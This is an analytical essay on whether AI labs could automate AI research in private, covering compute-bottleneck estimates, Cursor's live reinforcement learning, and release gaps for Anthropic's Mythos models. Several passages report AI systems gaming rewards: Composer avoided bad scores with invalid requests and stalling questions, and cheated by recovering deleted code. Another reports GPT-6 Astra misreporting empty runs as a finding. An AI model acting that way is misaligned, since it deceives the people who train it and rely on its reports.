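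With *K* as plain compute, σ is estimated at 2.58. But researchers may need to test ideas on models close in size to the lab's best one, and those models keep growing. So in a second version, Whitfill and Wu replaced compute with the number of near-frontier experiments it allows, which is experiment compute divided by the compute of a frontier training run. This gave a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In the worked example, a hundredfold increase in labour would raise research output about 35 times on the first estimate and not at all on the second.

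The answers differ because computation has become cheaper while frontier-sized experiments have become more expensive. As computation became cheaper relative to wages, labs bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose, which is how buyers behave when one input can readily replace the other. But models grew faster than computation got cheaper, so a test near the size of the best model cost more each year. Labs still spent a growing share of their budgets on such tests, which is how buyers behave when the price of something rises and they can't manage without it.

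Neither estimate is very solid. If experiment compute is always a third of training compute, the number of near-frontier experiments never changes, and Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this could make the second estimate badly wrong. Training compute also appears on both sides of the second equation, so its close fit to the data is weaker evidence than it seems. The first estimate has better data but depends on how they price compute, and an alternative method lowers it from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe their results as qualitatively similar in every check, but their own conditions for an explosion are far more demanding when the estimate is below 1. The margin of error around 0.89 includes 1.

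Adjusting for the size of training runs also gives a reason to distrust the first version as a whole. If plain compute were the right input, the adjustment shouldn't change the estimate, but it changes the estimate completely. The choice between the two versions therefore depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small experiments, which 27 data points on wages and chip prices can't show.

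### Forethought's case for weaker bottlenecks

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that the feedback from AI doing AI research could outweigh the growing difficulty of finding new ideas and lead to a software intelligence explosion. Davidson addressed the objection that limited compute would prevent this in a separate Forethought piece, *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note published a few months before Whitfill and Wu's estimates.

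Davidson was replying to Epoch AI, which had taken a σ of 0.7 from a study of labour and machinery in American manufacturing. With equal weights, this implies that AI software could never improve more than about six times as fast as today on the same chips, however many brilliant AI researchers a lab had. Other economic estimates put the ceiling between 2 and about 100 times today's pace.

Davidson thinks factories are a poor guide to AI research. Factory studies typically observe the ratio of labour to capital changing by a factor of about two, while automation could change it by a factor of thousands. The studies also tend to measure the short run. Over longer periods, firms reorganise their work to use more of whichever input is plentiful, which weakens the bottleneck, and fast AI workers might finish that reorganisation in days or weeks. Davidson seems right about factories, but his argument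 is mainly a reason to ignore the σ estimated from them. It doesn't establish whether the true σ for AI research is higher or lower.

His other arguments are about AI research itself. Economists' estimates cover adding more workers, but AI workers may also become smarter and faster. Eight AI researchers in a survey he cites guessed that a lab whose staff were all as good as its best employee would progress six times as fast as one whose staff were all at the median. Eight guesses are thin evidence, but the idea is plausible, because a better researcher gets more out of each experiment, which is rather like having extra compute. Automated researchers could also stop failing experiments early, or concentrate on improvements that take little compute to test, and a lab needs only one of these ways around the compute limit to work.

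Davidson also doubts that the speed-up from unlimited superhuman researchers would be capped below tenfold, and is somewhat sceptical of any cap below thirtyfold. His best guess for σ is between about 0.83 and 1. He argues that in this range the bottleneck makes little difference until AI labour has grown by several orders of magnitude.

The formula supports this only partly. With a hundred times the labour, output is 6 at σ = 0.83 and 10 at σ = 1. With a thousand times the labour, output is about 10 at σ = 0.83 and 32 at σ = 1, a threefold gap. So even with the bottleneck Davidson considers mild, a lab would lose most of its potential speed fairly early on. He puts the chance of an explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10 to 40%. He defines an explosion as at least a 100,000-fold gain in effective training compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) within a year,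 on the same hardware.

METR's later estimate that progress at Anthropic has doubled gives him some support. Cotra estimates that this required algorithms to improve two to three times as fast. At σ = 0.5 with equal weights, no amount of extra labour could quite have doubled research output, so it could hardly have sped up algorithmic progress that much. At σ = 0.8 it could have, if AI had made labour about 5 to 14 times as productive, compared with Cotra's 4 to 9. But on METR's lower estimate of a 1.4-fold speedup, even σ = 0.5 is possible. The evidence counts against compute being a very tight bottleneck at today's level of automation, though not decisively.

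### Whether small experiments are enough

Perhaps Davidson's most important argument is that labs need experiments, and compute is only a means of running them. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many experiments on models of a given capability. Better algorithms would then increase both inputs at once. Since the formula doubles output when both inputs double, there would be no ceiling, even at σ = 0.5.

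The argument fails if experiments have to be close to the size of the lab's largest training run, as Whitfill and Wu's second estimate assumes. A more efficient algorithm improves the experimental model and the frontier model by the same proportion, so the lab can still run only as many near-frontier experiments as before.

Davidson has two replies. First, researchers may be able to predict how a method will perform in a large model by testing it on ever smaller ones. Second, training runs grew much faster than the world's supply of AI compute over the previous decade, so fewer near-frontier experiments were possible. If these experiments were essential, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and he sees no sign that it did.

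The second reply is weaker than it looks because training runs grew throughout that decade. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that better pre-training algorithms raised efficiency about 1.5-fold a year in small models and 2.5-fold a year in frontier ones. If new methods help mostly in larger models, some of the past progress in algorithms might not have happened without more training compute, and a lab with a fixed stock of chips would lose that part.

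In a guest post for Epoch AI, Henry Josephson also treats as a crux whether the key algorithmic improvements carry over from small models to large ones. Epoch AI wrote in February 2026 that the argument for a compute bottleneck was suggestive but based on shaky evidence, and that automated researchers might plausibly find ways around the bottleneck. It added that some earlier analyses had used estimates of software progress that were too low, and that correcting them would make an explosion look more likely.

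### Why early evidence may not settle it

In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) brought together AI company researchers, forecasters and policy experts who disagreed about how far automation would go. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants often talked past each other because they pictured the process differently. In one picture, AI takes over a growing share of the research and each round of progress speeds up the next. Another starts the same way, but each unit of compute and other inputs yields too little scientific output to sustain the acceleration, and capabilities level off. In others, people remain central, either because some tasks resist automation (the Amdahl's law case) or because progress keeps creating new tasks that AI can't yet do.

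The workshop listed compute among the possible bottlenecks and reached no consensus on whether progress would speed up or level off. Toner and colleagues doubt that new data will resolve this in advance, since each side can explain away evidence against it. Someone who expects an explosion can say that a chip shortage will only last until AI systems learn to design experiments that need less compute. If research speeds up, someone who expects a plateau can say that it hasn't reached the limit yet.

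The production function gives a more mechanical reason for the same difficulty. Starting from one unit of each input, doubling labour alone raises output to 1.33 at σ = 0.5, 1.39 at σ = 0.8 and 1.46 at σ = 2. No lab could measure its own progress precisely enough to tell these apart. The curves separate clearly only after labour has grown many times over, and by then the outcome is already well under way.

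How labs divide their chips might show sooner whether labour can substitute for experiments. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) recommend that companies track how they distribute compute among uses and how much of their research budget goes on capital. If labour and experiments are substitutes, a lab with better AI workers should shift chips towards running those workers. If they are complements, it should eventually shift chips back to experiments. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute running AI coding work had grown 100-fold in six months. That is consistent with substitution, but also with any other value of σ, because a lab would do much the same when agents first became good enough to replace human coding. A share that kept rising after agents had taken over most of the coding would be better evidence of substitution.

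### Estimates from autumn 2026

In a newer paper, Cunningham and eight co-authors, including Whitfill and Wu, call the pair's 2025 findings inconclusive. They consider how much more research a lab gets done when its models improve by one point on Epoch AI's benchmark index, which avoids choosing a value for σ. That increase must be at least 15% for acceleration to sustain itself without more chips or people.

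The threshold comes from requiring the product of three numbers to exceed 1. The first is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by that of research inputs. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both triple every year, so this ratio is 1. The second is the gain in research per index point, which is unknown. The third is the number of index points that a proportional gain in algorithmic efficiency adds, which is about 6.5. The gain in research per index point therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15.

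Their rough estimate of the actual productivity gain is 9% per point. At that compound rate, the 16 points that Anthropic's models gained between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.8 would produce the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported with Mythos Preview. Greenblatt's estimate of a 1.6-fold gain would imply only 3% per point. But an average over more than a year can hide a recent rise, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been increasing.

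The threshold is also uncertain. The paper also lists an estimate that algorithmic efficiency grows tenfold a year, counting improvements at every stage of training. With that figure and the same growth in inputs, the threshold falls to about 7%, and the 9% gain exceeds it. The comparison shows which measurements are missing, but it's weak evidence that today's feedback loop can't sustain itself.

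Another calculation in the paper uses the share of a lab's research budget spent on compute to run AI workers. If the lab divides its money sensibly, the gain in research per index point should equal this share multiplied by how much a one-point improvement adds to each worker's value. Older data suggest that a point is worth 15 to 30% more copies of the same model. AI workers would therefore have to take up at least half of the research budget to reach the 15% threshold, and at the lower figure even the whole budget would fall slightly short. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on this share, but they think labs still spend little on AI workers compared with people and experiments.

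Tadepalli's estimate, from October 2026, is more favourable to an explosion. In this model, an explosion requires the range of tasks AI can't do to shrink fast enough and AI's research output per chip to rise fast enough. Tadepalli expresses each as a rate of return on research effort, which must reach 1 for the acceleration to sustain itself. The central estimates are 3.45 for the range of tasks and 1.07 for output per chip, barely above the threshold. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of 200,000 simulations with different inputs. Tadepalli warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion. The simulations are more informative about which condition is harder to meet, since output per chip had the lower return in 80% of them.

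Tadepalli uses a σ of 0.61, with a range from 0 to 0.83, and finds that it contributes only about 2% of the uncertainty. But this σ describes how well AI labour on some research tasks can make up for a shortage of human labour on others, and the model leaves out experiment compute. The 2% figure therefore doesn't make the dispute over experiments unimportant.

Including experiment compute could change the result a good deal. In the middle case of Whitfill and Wu's model, the σ between labour and experiment compute is 1 and there is no hard ceiling. Their condition for an explosion then counts only labour's share of the return on research. If labour and compute have equal weights, Tadepalli's 1.07 becomes about 0.54, far too low for an explosion. It would stay at 1.07 only if better algorithms cut the cost of experiments as quickly as the cost of AI workers, as Davidson expects. Otherwise,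 a lab that stopped adding chips would speed up while AI took over its researchers' work, then slow down as new ideas became harder to find. It would have to keep buying compute to hold its pace, however good its models were.

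## Cursor: whether a lab still needs data from outside users

The third premise of the decoupling argument is that a lab can get the training data it needs without outside users. Cursor, which makes a code editor with AI built in, is a useful test case because it trains models on its customers' behaviour within hours and has published its method. SpaceX, whose AI unit develops the Grok models, bought Cursor for $60 billion in August 2026 (Moon, 2026, *SpaceX has officially acquired AI coding startup Cursor*).

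Cursor relies heavily on reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, a program gives the attempt a score, called the reward, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The reward can come from a user's reaction or from an automatic check, such as running a test on the code. A lab can do without users to the extent that automatic checks cover the skills it cares about.

### How Cursor trains on live use

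Cursor's Tab model guesses what a programmer will do next and shows the guess as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. In 2025 it handled more than 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the programmer would accept with probability *p*, the expected reward for showing the suggestion is

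0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

The model therefore does best by showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%.

The method needs reactions to the current version of the model, because each update changes the behaviour earlier users reacted to. After each update, Cursor releases the new version and collects new reactions, which took 1.5 to 2 hours a round. The finished model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01, the number of accepted suggestions barely changed. Most of the gain seems to have come from leaving out suggestions that people would have rejected. That makes the editor less distracting, but the model isn't obviously better at programming.

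Composer is Cursor's coding agent. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, describe a similar loop, which Cursor was running by 2026:

1. Cursor releases a version of Composer and collects billions of tokens of users' interactions with it.
2. Software converts the users' reactions into rewards.
3. Cursor adjusts the model's values to make well-received behaviour more likely.
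4. It runs the new version through a set of tests to make sure nothing has become significantly worse.
5. If the results are good, it releases the new version and starts again.

A full cycle takes about five hours. Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which gives different users different versions. The rate at which the agent's edits stayed in the user's code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%. These gains are modest for so much data, but Cursor can repeat the cycle several times a day.

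Live feedback can also teach a model the wrong behavior. Cursor originally discarded examples in which Composer had made an invalid request to run a program or open a file. Composer learned to make such requests on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept it from receiving a bad score. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor fixed both problems by changing how it calculated the reward.

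### Tasks that a computer can check

Composer still does most of its learning on constructed tasks. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes one type, in which an agent removes a feature from a working program that has a large set of tests. The model in training then has to rebuild the feature and pass the tests. Composer 2.5 trained on 25 times as many constructed tasks as the previous version. It found ways to cheat on these tasks too, in one case by recovering part of the deleted code from a leftover cache file.

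Other constructed tasks start from the history of public software projects. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) explains how SWE-rebench filtered 450,000 proposed code changes. It kept a change only if at least one test failed beforehand, every failing test passed afterwards, and nothing else broke. Together with earlier filters, this left 21,336 tasks, or about 5%. This method doesn't require current users, but it does require code that people have already written and published.

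AI systems now do part of the work of building training environments. For Grok 4.5, which SpaceX's AI unit trained jointly with Cursor, engineers specified a problem and how to verify a solution, and large groups of agents then built and tested the environment. Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.5* estimates that some of these environments would have taken hundreds of engineers months to build. This fits the decoupling argument, since better models reduce the human work needed to produce training material for the next ones.

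AI research also generates a lot of feedback by itself. Each training run produces a training loss, which measures how badly the model predicts text. Researchers can time training to see whether a change made it faster, and they can get test scores within hours or days. Loss is only useful to a lab if it predicts something people care about. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) checked this on a smaller model. Cursor's researchers gave three copies different amounts of extra training on code, followed by identical reinforcement learning, and the copies with lower loss earned higher rewards. Three copies of one model are weak evidence, but such a link would let a lab judge many ideas without outside users.

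Progress has been fast where such feedback exists. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report for METR that models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation tasks. The length of task that models can complete with a 50% success rate has been doubling about every 3.6 months. Models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score, so training on tasks a computer can check may help with other tasks too.

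### The Goodhart argument

Goodhart's law is that a measure stops being a good measure once people start aiming at it. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, argues that this would happen in a closed lab. Automated researchers would raise scores on the lab's own tests, and the models would seem to approach superintelligence without getting much better at anything outside the lab.

Reed argues that models become good at what they practise. For most jobs, labs have plenty of writing about the work but no record of people doing it, which Reed compares to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Models that learn from less data don't solve this if the relevant data doesn't exist. Simulation is also limited, because a lab can't tell whether its model has improved without observing real outcomes, and some information, such as what buyers want, doesn't exist until people react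 to an actual offer. Reed concludes that models will learn most skills outside coding only through use across the economy.

Coding is Reed's main exception, because the text of a program is the work itself. This exception weakens Reed's argument against the third premise, since a closed lab could keep getting faster at building models even if those models improved slowly at law or sales. The argument is a serious objection to the idea that automated AI research quickly leads to superhuman ability at everything, but a weak objection to the idea that a lab can automate AI research in private.

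Even in coding, a test can be a poor guide to useful work. Reed points out that project maintainers would reject almost half of the solutions that pass automatic grading on SWE-Bench, a popular coding test. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* notes that Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 scored 73.3% on one version of that test, close to GPT-5's 74.9%, although the two were further apart on broader tests.

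### Results on real work in 2026

Epoch AI tested models on the kind of work that benchmarks tend to leave out. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that it gave six models 11 tasks from its own staff's work, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. Epoch graded the results by the standards it applies to employees, where 100% would mean that it could hand the task over to the model. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that in October the two highest-scoring models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Models did better on clearly defined work than on tasks that required judgement.

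One of the failures was in AI research. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but gave them so little room to answer that 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these empty runs as a key finding about the models' abilities. InnovationEval's agents also misreported their experiments, so automatic feedback in AI research seems to cover engineering much better than interpretation of results.

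The November results in Hong (2026), *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, support Reed in one respect. The two models roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index, but Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher on the real tasks, a difference that a lab looking only at the index would have missed. No model met the employee standard on any task. On the other hand, Fable 5.2 averaged about 82% (17 points above GPT-6.2 Astra's 65%), well above Fable 5.1's October score. If Epoch graded both rounds alike, Anthropic's models improved considerably at this work within weeks.

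The Remote Labor Index gives a broader picture by measuring how often AI agents complete real paid freelance projects, such as architecture, animation and data analysis, to a professional standard. The newsletter Import AI (2026) reports that the best result rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. Anthropic's November announcement of Fable 5.2 gives 41.3%. This suggests that labs are getting better at more than their own tests.

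Reed's board-game analogy, that Claude could write persuasive strategy advice for the card game Dominion without playing it well, also soon became outdated. By the autumn, Epoch AI had found AI performance above the human median at another complex game, Earthborne Rangers, and Mantell and Stewart report that the best models won over 90% of runs of the strategy game Slay the Spire at base difficulty. But a game has fixed rules and a clear winner, so these results don't address Reed's point about markets.

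None of this evidence comes from a closed lab. OpenAI and Anthropic have many customers and buy training tasks in a wide range of professions, so the gains could have come from customer data, the purchased tasks, or skills carrying over between fields. The failures are ambiguous for the same reason. More than a billion people use OpenAI's products, yet its best model still fell short on all of Epoch's tasks, so having users isn't enough.

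### What Cursor's data did for Grok

SpaceX's work with Cursor comes closer to a direct test, because SpaceX's AI unit gained a large supply of user data at once. Grok 4.5's training included trillions of tokens from Cursor, showing how programmers work and interact with agents. Handy AI's *Model Drop* reports that the model scored 54 on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, 16 points more than the previous Grok but behind Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. Part of the gain presumably came from the new training environments and other changes.

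Cursor's *Introducing Grok 4.7* reports that Grok 4.7 scored 46.3% on CursorBench 4.0, the company's own coding test, behind Fable 5.1 at 51.8%. Grok 4.7 beat Fable 5.1 at legal work and electrical engineering, where records of programmers' behaviour would presumably help least. Anthropic has coding customers too, so this doesn't compare a lab with users to one without. But the results fit the idea that user data helps a company catch up more than it helps the leader pull ahead.

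### Employees, contractors and partners

A lab's own staff are its most convenient substitute for outside users. Cursor built CursorBench from its engineers' real sessions with agents. The median task requires changes to 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two versions of SWE-bench. The median request is 390 characters long, compared with 1,185 or more in the public tests. Employees evidently write the terse, ambiguous requests that standard tests lack. But they work on a narrow range of problems, and their work can leak into training data. Cursor left Grok 4.5's CursorBench score out of its launch results because an old copy of Cursor's code had ended up in the training data.

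Whether a lab has enough staff to replace outside users depends on the kind of feedback it needs. To match Tab's 400 million daily requests, 5,000 employees would each have to make 80,000 a day. Staff could more plausibly supply enough feedback for agents. If a thousand people each used $600 worth of tokens a day, as OpenAI's median researcher does, they would produce 20 billion tokens a day even at $30 per million, which is probably on the scale of Composer's training cycles. A large lab could therefore collect a lot of agent feedback internally, but nearly all of it would come from people doing AI research.

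Kourabi and Patel describe contractors from other professions, including doctors, lawyers and finance specialists, who design tasks, write model answers and set the grading rules. Labs also buy working copies of websites for agents to practise on, at about $20,000 each. OpenAI has bought hundreds for several million dollars in total, which is very little compared with what it spends on compute.

Contractors can also reproduce some of the mess of real work. Surge AI supplies labs with human-made data, and its test *DAYJOB* (2026) contains 50 tax cases with 1,789 files. In one, a client asks whether to sell a flat in October 2026 or January 2027. An agent correctly said that either date would preserve a large tax exemption, but failed to mention that the client would lose it if the sale was delayed past August 2027. An experienced accountant knows to raise this and can write a task that checks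 for it.

Selected partners can supply harder problems. The research firm SemiAnalysis worked with 14 specialist data companies on 206 tasks in fields such as chip design, biology and finance. The best model scored only 12% in *GDPx*, which introduced the test (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026). Later that month, *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first, although it had scored far below Fable 5.2 on Epoch's tasks. Because the better model differed between these two careful sets of realistic tasks, a lab would be unwise to rely on a few partners' work to represent everyone else's.

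Access to this material depends on trust. Several labs largely stopped buying from Scale AI, once a leading data contractor, after Meta absorbed most of it, because they didn't want Meta to see which data they wanted most. Customers have similar worries. A company may be willing to use a lab's product but not to let the lab train on its files. The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* describes an internal inquiry at Cursor shortly before the takeover closed.

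### Which skills depend on outside users

Outside users do little to improve a model's skills at tasks a computer can score, such as mathematics, speeding up training code and programming to a precise specification. Choosing research directions and interpreting experiments are much harder to score, but most customers know nothing about them. The lab's own researchers are the best people to teach a model these skills.

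In everyday programming and office work, data from users helps with unclear requests, unusual software and matters of taste. Contractors can cover the common cases, but a large public supplies more of the rare ones. A lab may not lose much by delaying a release, because Cursor's five-hour cycle suggests it could collect feedback quickly once the model was out. Selling an older model in the meantime would be only a partial substitute, since users would be reacting to that model's behaviour. The records would still be useful as examples, as Cursor's were for Grok 4.5.

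A lab still needs outside people for skills that depend on how others respond, such as judging when a suggestion is welcome, selling, negotiating or designing something people will want to buy. Experts can guess how people will respond, but the lab can't check those guesses without trying them on real people, and in business the response may take months. A lab could run such businesses itself, as Reed suggests some may, but it would then have customers again. So the third premise is probably close to true for a lab whose immediate aim is faster AI research, and probably false for one that expects to master the rest of the economy from inside its data centres.

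## Claude Mythos: models used inside a lab before the public gets them

The fourth premise of the decoupling argument is that a lab gains more from using its best model on its own research than from releasing it. Labs usually do both, giving a model to staff first and customers later. The practical question is whether a head start is worth more to the lab than the sales it misses by waiting, and for how long. Anthropic's Claude Mythos models are a good case to study because their release dates are public and METR has published scores for some models that only Anthropic's staff could use.

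### From staff use in February to a pause in November

Most Anthropic employees could use an early version of Mythos Preview from late February 2026, according to a chart from METR's report on Anthropic that Jacob Brinton uses in *If it's not safe for the public*. On 7 April, Anthropic released a stronger version only to selected organisations, which used it to secure their own software under a programme called Project Glasswing.

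The public had no access to a model of this class until 9 June, when Anthropic released Mythos 5 and Fable 5. *Behold Mythos!* explains that the two are the same model, except that Fable 5 limits what users can do. Anyone could buy access to Fable 5, but Mythos 5 stayed restricted. Both cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens. When one of Fable 5's safeguards triggers, an older Opus model answers instead. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that this did not happen in at least 95% of sessions, and that it had wanted to make the model generally available as soon as it safely could.

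Three days later Anthropic took both models offline. ABC News reports in *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) that the US government had ordered the company to stop foreign nationals from using them. Anthropic disabled them for everyone and called the order disproportionate (Stanciuc, 2026, *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models*). The Commerce Department then lifted the controls, and access began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

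Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, according to the software company Hyrax, and announced Fable 5.2 on 9 November. Later that month its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), disclosed in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had paused general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. The company had also delayed pre-training its next model by at least six weeks, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*.

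Anthropic's researchers had meanwhile reorganised their work around the internal models. *Anthropic最强Model 4首次曝光！RSI狂飙2倍速* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 新智元, summarises METR's interviews with 11 of them in late September. Some give agents ten research ideas at once and see which work. Anthropic ran an internal bounty scheme to encourage people to try ideas they would normally have considered too wild. One researcher had cut the time from idea to finished experiment by 80% and was now limited only by ideas and compute.

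### Safety reasons and commercial effects

Anthropic gave a safety reason for both of the restrictions it chose. In April it cited the model's hacking ability, and outside evidence supports this. In June 2026 Epoch AI combined the results of cybersecurity tests into one index and placed the April version of Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. In November Anthropic cited the state of the misuse filters. The government caused the weeks offline in June, so they aren't evidence of whether Anthropic wants to keep its models to itself.

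Whatever the motive, the restrictions had commercial effects. For months, most rivals couldn't buy Mythos Preview or use it in their own research, while Anthropic's staff could use it in theirs. Anthropic also gave up the revenue from selling it to the public.

Safety and commercial advantage are hardest to separate in Fable 5's safeguards. According to Mowshowitz's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the safeguards cover work on frontier models as well as cybersecurity and biology, and trigger on about 5% of a typical user's requests. A rival lab would presumably trigger them far more often, because its business is frontier models. Stopping outsiders from automating AI research is a reasonable precaution, but it also denies competitors the best available research assistant. Anthropic's redactions to METR's report could also serve safety, commercial advantage or both.

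Withholding a model from the public does little to reduce the risk that the model itself misbehaves. "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe," an Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, who links unreleased models to some of the industry's most shocking incidents, including the hack of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports a warning from research fellows Alan Chan and Sam Manning that labs have often not deployed safeguards on internal use. So a good safety reason for keeping Mythos Preview from the public isn't a reason to use it in AI research, which Anthropic did because it makes research faster.

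### Brinton's measurement of the release gap

The release gap is the difference, in time or capability, between a lab's best internal model and its best public one. It is simplest to measure in time. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public about three and a half months after most of its staff had Mythos Preview, or nine weeks after the stronger April version. OpenAI kept GPT-4 internal for longer, six months, but models were improving more slowly then.

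For each day from late February to late September 2026, Brinton compared the best model most staff could use with the best one the public could use. The comparison used scores from AECI, Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's benchmark index. The average gap was about 5 points, or 5.4 if the public's loss of Fable 5 in June is taken into account. METR's scores for the end of that period show a similar gap of 4.1 points, with an unreleased model called Model 4 at 178.6 and the best public model, Opus 5.5, at 174.5.

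How many months this represents depends on how fast Anthropic's models improve. They gained about 15 points a year on AECI before October 2025 and have gained about 29 a year since. METR is quite unsure how large the speed-up is, and Bot Mutiny says a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times the old pace wouldn't be surprising.

| Assumed pace | Points a year | Time to gain 5 points |
|---|---|---|
| Pace before October 2025 | 15 | 4.0 months |
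| 1.3 times that pace | 19.5 | 3.1 months |
| METR's central estimate since October 2025 | 29 | 2.1 months |
| 3 times the old pace | 45 | 1.3 months |

Two months is probably the best single figure. METR tested whether the models had made a one-off jump and would then return to the old pace, or had moved to a faster pace that would last. It fitted both patterns to models up to Mythos 5 and used them to predict the scores of four later models. According to 新智元, the faster pace gave better predictions in 81% of statistical resamples, with an error of 1.9 points compared with 3.9 for the one-off jump, though four models are a small test.

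Brinton's figure of two months is shorter than the wait for Fable 5 because it is an average that includes the weeks after each release, when the public had almost caught up. At 29 points a year, a lag of three and a half months would mean a gap of more than 8 points, and the gap may well have been about that large just before some releases.

Several features of the calculation could make the gap look larger than it was. The period begins just as Mythos Preview opened an unusually wide gap, so an average that included the previous winter would presumably be lower. The early version was also weaker than the April one. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* notes that Anthropic's published score for Mythos Preview belongs to the April version, while METR's time-horizon test used the early one, which did worse than that score predicted. Brinton's series starts with a model labelled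 as early, so METR's chart may already allow for this. The choice of index also matters, because AECI relies heavily on Anthropic's internal tests. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that outsiders who estimated Mythos Preview's score on Epoch AI's public index found it roughly on trend.

Other features make the gap look too small. Brinton's dates are for most employees, and the teams that train a model presumably use it earlier. The index also ignores Fable 5's safeguards, which pass frontier AI research requests to Opus, so Opus may often have been the best public model for outsiders doing that research.

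Staff can also use a model much more heavily than the public can. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford, who estimates that AI companies use something like 10,000 times as much compute with their models as ordinary users have. This is a loose figure, but METR's data give some idea of the costs. On agentic coding tests, Model 4 read about 10 million tokens per task and wrote 94,000. At Fable 5's list prices, one such task would cost about $105, before any discount. A researcher who wants to run hundreds of these tasks to explore an idea would get much more help inside Anthropic than outside it.

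A 5-point gap is therefore a fair measure of how far the public's view of AI lags behind, but a poor guide to how much the head start speeds up a lab. Staff surveys give a rough idea of the speedup. Anthropic's employees reported that AI made them 1.3 to 1.4 times as productive in spring 2025, about 5 times in June 2026 with Mythos 5 and about 12 times in October with Model 4. The fitted growth rate is 3.9-fold a year, so a model two months newer makes staff about 25% more productive (3.9^(2/12) ≈ 1.25). If research output grows with the square root of labour, as Cotra assumed, the lab would do about 12% more research than with the best public model. The self-reports are probably too high, and part of the growth comes from people learning to manage agents. A gap of this size therefore looks useful to a lab but not decisive, unless the benefit builds up over many generations of models.

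### Astra at OpenAI

Thibault Sottiaux said that GPT-6 Astra was probably OpenAI's biggest competitive advantage before its general release, which suggests a larger benefit. His team brought plans forward by six months, to launch at DevDay, OpenAI's developer conference, instead of in mid-2027.

The remark was about how soon Sottiaux expected to finish future work, so it doesn't mean that OpenAI's internal models were six months ahead of its public ones. It also concerned software products, where coding agents help most, so AI research might gain much less from the same model.

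OpenAI released Astra anyway, giving up what Sottiaux considered its biggest advantage. One likely reason is that it already had a better model. On 8 September, three days after his post, the company announced that a "next-generation model significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra" had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open question about the equations of fluid flow. Liberty concludes that by the time competitors get one generation of a model, the lab may already be using the next.

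A lab can therefore release every model it builds and still always have a better one to itself. Each model's successor is nearly ready when the model is released, so the lab loses much less than it would by giving up its only lead. It is harder to say whether this helps the lab pull ahead of its rivals, because the release gap measures its lead over the public. If OpenAI and Anthropic each have private models a few months ahead of their public ones, the two head starts largely cancel out. A company with weak models of its own loses most. Liberty mentions a report that Meta spends billions of dollars a year on Claude, and any customer who uses Claude for AI research always works with an older model than Anthropic's staff use.

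### Patel's argument about incentives

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, expects the gap between labs' internal and public models to grow by default. He argues that as AI research speeds up, releasing the best model will have more downsides and fewer benefits for a lab, until the leading labs stop releasing anything close to what they use themselves. To prevent this, he wants a rule that adds a public release to the waiting period Amodei has proposed.

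If progress speeds up while the delay before release stays the same, the capability gap between internal and public models grows. A four-month delay meant a 5-point gap at Anthropic's old pace and would mean almost 10 points now. But the measured gap hasn't clearly grown. The 4.1 points between Model 4 and Opus 5.5 were slightly below the average since February, although Opus 5.5 was at most a few weeks old, which would have made the gap unusually small.

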